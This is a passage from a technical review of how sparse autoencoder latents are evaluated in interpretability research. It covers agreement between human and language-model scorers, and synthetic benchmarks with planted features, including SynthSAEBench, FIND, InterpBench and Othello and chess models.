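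Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its concepts, so a prior from SigLIP could favour it. On the vision transformer, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 0.052 with that prior but 0.028 without it, and each average has a standard error of about 0.02. People's answers still favour Linear Explanations, but less decisively than the headline result suggests.

### Agreeing on 97% of answers, with a correlation of 0.74

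Few studies of SAEs use people on this scale. More often, a language model scores the latents and a few people check a small sample of its scores. In *C²R*, Jin and colleagues checked their scorer, GPT-5 mini, this way. Three annotators each worked through 30 latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they read the activating examples, wrote their own explanation, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the latent. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between the human and model scores was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators.

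The two figures are compatible. The match rate measures agreement on single passages, most of which do not activate the latent and are easy to reject. The correlation compares the scores of whole latents. These scores were nearly all high, with averages between 0.88 and 0.92 for the five types of SAE in the study. When scores differ so little, a single answer can change a latent's rank.

A rough calculation gives about the right numbers. A match rate of 97.3% leaves 12 disagreements in an annotator's 450 predictions. If they fall on 12 different latents, each one moves a score by 1/15, or 0.067. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, a typical difference between latents is no larger than the effect of one disagreement, and the correlation is about 0.75.

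GPT-5 mini can therefore stand in for these annotators in judging whether a given passage fits, but it is less reliable for deciding which of two good latents people would find easier to predict. The same caution applies to differences between SAEs. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 100 latents per method from 1 to 5. Their own method averaged 4.44, and the next best averaged 4.25. They also checked GPT-4o's ratings against people's, but an automated measure can agree well with people overall and still exaggerate small differences, as NPMI did.

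The match rate also suggests that people and the model made the same mistakes. If the 30 latents were typical, about 8% of the model's predictions were wrong. Since people disagreed with the model on only 2.7% of passages, they must have given the same wrong answer as the model for most of its errors. Perhaps the examples did not contain the information needed to get these passages right, in which case a human judge is no better than a model.

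Other recent studies report similar agreement. Liu and colleagues had two people check 40 of the latents that their agent DAFI had explained. The two agreed with each other on 92.5% of pass/fail decisions. One agreed with the automatic judge on 92.5% and the other on 95%. But they were rating how plausible each explanation was, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. Agreement was only 70% on how a latent's activating inputs relate to its effect on the output.

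In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave the judges a correct answer to compare with each explanation. On 68 explanations of network components, agreement between two people was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the language models' agreement with them was 0.76. This is good evidence that language models can grade explanations when the correct answer is known, but most latents have no known correct answer.

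### Where human judgement falls short

People are too slow to check whole dictionaries. At 20 seconds per question, one person would need about 1,300 hours to answer 15 intruder questions for each of 16,000 latents. Hoyle and colleagues set a minimum of 15 people per topic and paid them $15 an hour. With the same number of people per latent and the same pay, checking one small dictionary would cost about $300,000. Importance sampling would help with tests of explanations, but it needs a model that can already predict the answers reasonably well.

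Researchers therefore use small samples, which leave a lot of uncertainty. With 56 latents, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.90. With 30 latents, a correlation of 0.74 has an interval of about 0.52 to 0.87. These intervals account only for the choice of latents, and the result might also change with another subject model, type of SAE or group of readers.

The choice of readers matters most when the subject is specialised. Chang and colleagues removed proper names from their topics because early tests required too much general knowledge, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may favour simple explanations over ones that take expertise to apply. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the intruder task to 141 latents of a model that predicts protein structure. Accuracy was significantly better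 than chance for 61 of them. The other 80 may follow no pattern, or a pattern in protein chemistry that the judge did not know, and the score is the same in both cases. An expert could settle some of these cases, but could not recognise a pattern that biologists have not yet discovered.

People also see misleading patterns. Human annotators found clear patterns in the sentences that most activated BERT's neurons, but the patterns for the same neuron conflicted between collections of text. The intruder task has the same weakness if all its passages come from one collection. Its intruders are also usually unrelated to the latent, so a reader who wrongly thinks that a latent for dogs responds to all animals will still spot an intruder about tax law.

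Finally, people in these tests see only what activates a latent, so their agreement can't show that the network learned the latent's pattern or uses it. They would easily pass an intruder test on the latent for the word "record", even though it comes from a network with random weights. They would also easily pass one on a latent for French text, even if the network's later layers didn't use information about the language.

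## What do tests with planted features show?

People and language models can both misread a latent, and in a trained network we don't have the correct interpretation to check them against. Researchers can get around this by building the data or the model themselves, planting known features in it, and checking whether an interpretability method finds them.

Some benchmarks test whether an SAE can recover planted directions. The researcher chooses a list of directions, generates activation vectors from them, and trains an SAE on those vectors. The directions have no meaning in words, so this doesn't test the explainer or the scorer. Other benchmarks test explainers and scorers on planted meanings, without an SAE. The researcher builds a unit that responds to road transport, for example, and checks whether the explainer identifies that meaning. Neither kind of benchmark covers the whole process.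 Even if an SAE recovers every planted direction, its latents may still get bad labels. An explainer that identifies every planted meaning may later be used on latents that match no feature of the network.

### Building activations from known directions

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a standard set of artificial activations for comparing SAEs. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A program sets up the features and then generates each activation vector as follows:

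1. Every feature gets a random direction of length 1, and an optimisation step pushes the directions apart. Even so, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.
2. Every feature gets a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of being active. A few features are common and most are rare, with base probabilities from 40% down to 0.05%.
3. For each new vector, the program draws a number for every feature from a normal distribution, and the feature is active if its number exceeds the threshold Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is 0.25 for a probability of 40% and 3.29 for one of 0.05%. The draws are correlated, so some features tend to be active together.
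4. Each active feature gets a random strength, which averages between 4 and 5.
5. The program applies a hierarchy. It arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of four siblings can be active at a time, as an animal may be a dog or a bird but not both. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
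6. The program adds everything up:

$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**<sub>*i*</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *c<sub>i</sub>* is its strength (zero if it is inactive), and **b** is a constant. About 34 features are active in an average vector.

The program corrects for the hierarchy, which would otherwise make child features too rare. Suppose a child should be active in 1% of vectors and its parent is active in 10%. Only a tenth of the child's draws are kept, so the program draws the child at a rate of 10%, plus a little more to allow for competition from siblings.

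The SAE receives only **x** as input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any dictionary has latents.

Researchers score the result in two main ways. One is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which Song and colleagues used to compare two dictionaries. Here, the true directions replace the second dictionary. MCC pairs each latent with a different feature and averages over the pairs, so it covers only 4,096 of the 16,384 features. A latent that points halfway between two perpendicular features contributes 0.71 to the average, while an exact match contributes 1.

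The other measure is F1, which tests whether the latents are active at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector of the feature whose direction is closest. If a feature is active in 100 vectors and its latent in 120, and both are active in 88, precision is 0.73, recall is 0.88 and F1 is 0.80. The SAE's score is the average over its latents. Two latents can be matched to the same feature here, so a feature that no latent tracks does not lower the score directly.

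### Good reconstruction without recovery

The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88. In this design, the first few latents must reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so must several progressively larger groups of latents. Logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled vectors, but their score shows that a linear readout could detect these features almost perfectly, so the SAEs missed information that was available in the activations.

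The Matryoshka SAEs also had the highest MCC, despite their poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance of the five designs, but low MCC and F1. They choose latents one at a time, picking the latent that best fits the activation, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the process on the remainder.

An exaggerated example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation consists of a single feature of strength 1, and no latent points in its direction. Two perpendicular latents have cosine similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 with the feature. Subtracting the first latent's contribution removes 0.7², or 49%, of the activation's squared length, and subtracting the second's removes another 36%. The SAE has reconstructed 85% of the squared length with two latents, neither of which is the feature.

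Such partial overlaps are more common when more features share a space. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features fixed. As the space got more crowded, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for matching pursuit, even though matching pursuit's MCC and F1 dropped. They conclude that this design exploits accidental overlaps between features. In a language model, where only the reconstruction can be checked, the rise in explained variance would have looked like an improvement.

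Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect, raising explained variance and slightly lowering F1. This fits earlier work in which SAEs mixed features that often occur together into one latent.

### A more crowded space

Korznikov and colleagues got much worse results in their synthetic experiment. They planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs of four designs. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set its sparsity to the true value of 20.

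In one version, all features were equally common. Three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one of them, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter limit allowed fewer alternative solutions.

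In the other version, some features were much more common than others, as in real data. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

High explained variance is less surprising here than it sounds, because an SAE can explain over half of the variance by learning only the most common 9% of features. Korznikov and colleagues drew the probabilities uniformly on a log scale, from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100, so those features account for about 59% of all activity.

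The setting is also harsher than *SynthSAEBench*. Korznikov and colleagues wanted a realistic ratio of latents to dimensions, and used 32, the same as in their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. But Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and random directions overlap much more in 100. A typical feature has a similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in *SynthSAEBench*. The other active features also create more noise. If *k* features of equal strength are active in *n* dimensions, the others shift the reading along any one feature's direction by about

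$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}$$

times that strength. This is 0.44 for 20 features in 100 dimensions, and 0.21 for 34 features in 768.

The recovery figure from Korznikov and colleagues also counts every feature, including about a third that are active less than once in 10,000 samples. The rarest feature in *SynthSAEBench* is active once in 2,000 samples on average, and the benchmark's F1 score covers only features that some latent resembles. In other respects, their experiment is easier, because the features have no hierarchy or correlations and the SAE has the right number of latents.

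The 7% to 9% is therefore not an estimate of how many features SAEs recover from language models. Even the ranking of designs depends on the setting, since Matryoshka SAEs came first in *SynthSAEBench* and failed here. But crowding cannot fully explain the failures, because TopK's near-perfect result when the features were equally common shows that the data contained enough information to find them. Both experiments also support the conclusion that explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the right features.

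Marks and colleagues developed a repair using planted features. Their pairs of SAEs sometimes agreed on latents that matched nothing in the data. Bad starting weights often caused these false matches and could usually be recognised within the first 100 training steps. Restarting runs with bad starting weights, and rewarding the two SAEs for learning similar latents, eliminated the false matches. On GPT-2, the same method reduced reconstruction error by up to 21%, but it is unknown whether it also made the latents more accurate.

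### Testing the tests

Planted features can also show whether the usual benchmarks give better SAEs higher scores. Chanin audited SAEBench using planted features and two checks on real language models.

The first check was whether each measure gives consistent scores. Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on one SAE with about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. The last column of the table is 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five scores. This is the smallest difference between two SAEs, each tested once, that is reliable at the 95% level.

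| Measure | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

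(Targeted probe perturbation is the test that removes the latents for one class, such as dentists.)

Autointerpretability does fairly well on this check because averaging over many latents removes most of the noise that van der Ben and colleagues found in individual scores.

In the second check, Chanin tested whether scores improve as an SAE trains, using 28 snapshots saved during the training of each of four SAEs. With 500 latents removed, scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With ten latents removed, the usual setting for spurious correlation removal, scores still fell for two of the four SAEs.

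Chanin then trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each, to test whether the measures could distinguish similar SAEs. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly did, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets. On many of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Autointerpretability was not among the seven, so it may give the same score when repeated without showing which variant is better.

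To check the tests against planted features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on *SynthSAEBench* and wrote artificial versions of the tests. A sparse probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. Chanin then used Spearman correlation to compare the SAEs' ranking on each test with their ranking by MCC.

Sparse probing tracked MCC well. With one latent per task, the correlation was 0.70 for tasks about single features that the SAEs could be expected to learn. But sparse probing stopped being useful for good SAEs. With 16 latents per task, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

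Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with MCC at its usual setting (−0.03). For spurious correlation removal, the correlation with MCC was 0.65 with ten latents removed and −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, with the true directions as its latents and exactly the right activations. On spurious correlation removal with ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one.

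It is uncertain how far the synthetic results carry over to language models. When Chanin changed the statistics of the artificial features, the correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a measure that works on one set of artificial features could fail on another. But the decline during training occurred on a real language model, so the case against these two tests does not depend on the synthetic data.

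Chanin could not check autointerpretability against planted features, because each one, such as feature 1,347, is only a direction and a probability. It has no text for an explainer to read and no meaning to explain. Chanin could not use RAVEL either, because it requires a language model whose answers researchers can change. To test explanations, researchers have to plant something that words can describe.

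### Planting a meaning

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Explainers can run a function on inputs they choose but cannot see how it works. Most of the functions transform numbers or strings of letters. The other 275 resemble parts of a language model. Of these, 140 respond to words on one topic, such as Greek mythology, 60 respond to either of two topics, and 75 apply a factual relation, such as giving the capital of a country. Most of the relations have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in Asia.

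A language model, Vicuna-13B, runs these 275 functions. For one of them, the researchers tell it to answer 1 if a word is related to road transport and 0 if not. They use the probability it gives to 1 as the activation. "Car" gets 0.98, "bicycle" 0.41, "train" 0.13 and "boat" 0.0004.

The researchers know the topic of such a function, but the topic does not fully determine how the function behaves. They tested each function on ten related words chosen by people and ten words from other topics. Across all topics, the related words averaged 0.85 and the other words 0.08. But the hiking function gave words about hiking an average of only 0.38, so an accurate explanation of its behaviour might have to differ from the planted label.

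Schwettmann and colleagues first had GPT-4 judge whether an explainer's description agreed with the true one, but it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same. They switched to a matching test, in which a language model reads the explainer's description and picks which of three examples fits it. For Greek mythology, the examples might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". Each function has ten such questions, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

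The researchers knew the true descriptions, so they could test the judge separately from the explainer, which is impossible for ordinary latents. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly when given the true description.

| Judge | Strings | Topics | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Vicuna-13B, fine-tuned for the task | 96% | 98% | 100% |

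With plain Vicuna as the judge, even perfect explanations would have scored little better than guesses. The study for SPAR had no such check on its scorer, Claude Haiku, which gave expert explanations low scores.

The researchers used the fine-tuned judge, whose high accuracy is partly due to training on the same functions. A version of Vicuna both ran the functions and graded the descriptions, so the grading could repeat any mistake Vicuna made about a topic. To check this, people took the same matching tests with descriptions written by GPT-4, and their scores correlated at about 0.9 with the judge's for both topics and relations. But the wrong options usually came from unrelated functions, so people and the judge seldom had to make fine distinctions.

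The main results compare an agent that chose its own test words with an explainer that read ten fixed examples, two of them related to the function. GPT-4 was both the agent and the explainer.

| Function | Agent | Fixed examples | Agent, starting from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The agent by itself often failed on narrow topics because it began with words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't show whether a function responds to spiders. This supports the design of later agents such as SAGE, which start from activating examples. Across the benchmark, the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

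The grading has a weakness that still matters, even though those models are now outdated. The agents almost never found the exceptions in the relations, yet their descriptions scored slightly higher for relations with an exception than for those without. Only two of the ten questions concerned the exception, so a description that left it out could still get at least eight right. Explanations of latents with gaps, such as the latent for words starting with S, can also score well without mentioning the gaps.

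### Networks built to a plan

The functions in *FIND* are instructions to a language model, not parts of a network that carry out a computation. A tool called Tracr plants the computation itself by compiling short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Researchers therefore know what each part of the compiled network does. But most of its weights and activations are zero, and its features are not in superposition, so a method that works on it may fail on a trained network.

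Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow the same kind of plan. Suppose one step of a program counts repeated words, and the designer assigns that step to a particular attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). Training then involves three penalties:

- The network should give the right answer on ordinary input.
- If the researchers replace the head's output with its output on another text, the answer should change exactly as it would if the counting step in the program had received that text.
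- If they do the same to a component that has no place in the plan, the answer should stay the same.

An earlier method used only the first two, and networks trained that way could pass both even though components outside the plan still affected the answer. The benchmark has 86 networks. In the 16 main ones, the interventions had the intended result in every validation case.

With this method, researchers can know what a network uses as well as what it represents, which neither *SynthSAEBench* nor *FIND* can show. So far, though, they have mainly used it to compare methods that search for circuits. Gupta and colleagues point out that a good SAE should recover the values computed at each step of the program. They did not test this because each network performs only one task and has too few features for superposition. They also say that the benchmark is not suited to judging descriptions in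 words.

Weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights at zero, are an intermediate case. Their features are not planted, but they are simple enough for people to trace some circuits by hand. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran their agent on the neurons of one such network, without an SAE, and it found neurons for Python syntax that researchers had already identified manually. This agreement is encouraging, although it covers only neurons that people had already explained.

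### Board games

Board games give researchers known features to look for in a network that learned by itself. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced the approach with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over their opponent's. The researchers trained a small language model, OthelloGPT, on lists of moves. It never saw a board or the rules, but predicting legal moves is easier if it keeps track of the discs. A program can work out the position after every move, so researchers know which facts about the board the network could be representing.

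Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used OthelloGPT and a similar chess model to test SAEs. They listed 128 facts about the Othello board (a black or a white disc on each square) and 768 about the chessboard, such as "there is a knight on f3". Their coverage score takes the latent that best detects each fact and averages the resulting F1 scores:

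$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i F_1(f_i,g)$$

*G* is the list of facts, and *F*<sub>1</sub>(*f<sub>i</sub>*, *g*) is the F1 of latent *i* as a detector of fact *g*. A second score, board reconstruction, combines latents. The researchers use 1,000 games to find latents that detect some fact with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a fact is true whenever any of the latents found for it is active, and calculate the F1 for the whole board.

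| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained and random networks differ greatly in both games. The gap between coverage and reconstruction shows how the SAEs divide up the board. Suppose a latent is active only when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled, and the king has castled in 30% of the positions with a knight on f3. The latent's precision for the knight is 1 and its recall is 0.3, so its F1 is 0.46. Several such latents together can still locate the knight reliably. Low coverage therefore means that few single latents match a fact on the list, but the latents together may still contain nearly complete information about the board.

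Neither score involves an explanation. Facts about a board are easy to put into words, so researchers could in principle use the same models to test explainers and scorers too.

Later studies have extended the approach. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features. *Playing Dumb* (2026) uses known facts to choose between SAEs. While training an SAE on a chess model, the researchers saved versions of it and kept the one that best matched 29 properties of the position and 64 piece locations. They then studied the model with a separate set of concepts, so that the SAE was not tested on the facts used to select it.

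Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked at rules instead of positions. They inserted illegal moves into Othello games and tried to detect them from how far OthelloGPT's activations moved between one turn and the next. The AUROC was about 0.68 with raw activations. They also tried the latents of eight SAE designs, several of which gave a higher AUROC, with the best reaching about 0.75. The choice of SAE clearly mattered in this test of whether latents are useful for a task with a known answer.

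Othello may be a poor stand-in for language in one respect. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that SAEs for Othello have many more latents active at once than SAEs for language models. In the late layers of its Othello model, close to 128 were active, which is also the number of dimensions. SAEs rely on sparsity, so a design that does well on Othello may not be the best one for text.

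### Who decides what counts as a feature?

The main objection to all these tests is that the designer decides in advance what a feature is. In *SynthSAEBench*, a feature is a fixed direction that is either off or active to some degree. An SAE makes the same assumption, so a high score would show only that the SAE works if the assumption is true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that no one knows how many features a language model has or how correlated and crowded they are, and that real networks may contain structure that no one has thought to include in a benchmark.

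This problem comes up in practice with board games. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents tend to describe the chessboard from the point of view of the player to move, as in "my king is pinned", while a natural list of chess features would include "the white king is pinned". If they had used that list with positions from both sides' turns, good latents would have scored badly. They avoided this by recording activations only before White's moves.

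Facts that accurately describe the board may not be the facts the network uses. Cao and colleagues cite a study of a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games. When different openings led to the same position, the model predicted a next move after some of them that it rejected after others. A probe could read the board from such a network, even though the network did not treat the position as a single state.

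Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that failure in the easiest case is still informative. If an SAE cannot recover features that really are directions, even with unlimited data, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, where the features may be harder to find. People often blame disappointing results on features that are not directions. That cannot explain the results in *SynthSAEBench*, where the planted features are all directions and the SAEs still fall well short of the probes.

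This reply is partly convincing, but a synthetic test is not easier in every respect. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is simpler than a language model because it has no hierarchy, but its 100 dimensions may make it more crowded, so a method could fail there and do better on real activations. The SAEs are evidently at fault, but the assumption about directions could be wrong too. The result therefore doesn't establish Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion that the bottleneck is the SAEs and not the assumption.

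*SynthSAEBench* also reports that its synthetic data reproduces several patterns known from language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, and matching pursuit SAEs do badly despite good reconstruction. This makes the synthetic data more credible, but some of the support comes from measures that Chanin's audit later found unreliable. Agreement with sparse probing, which passed most of the checks, should count for more.

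The same asymmetry applies to explanations. Schwettmann and colleagues describe *FIND* as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for explaining a real network. An explainer that cannot identify a function for road transport will probably fail on a latent with two meanings and several exceptions, but success shows only that it can recognise the kind of concept the test's designers thought of. The agents had trouble with spiders because they did not think of the right words to try.

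Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose testing assumptions about what features are by building synthetic data under rival theories, such as features being curves instead of straight directions, and comparing how SAEs train on each dataset with how they train on a language model. If the curved data gave the closer match, that would be evidence that the language model's own features are curved, even though no one planted them.
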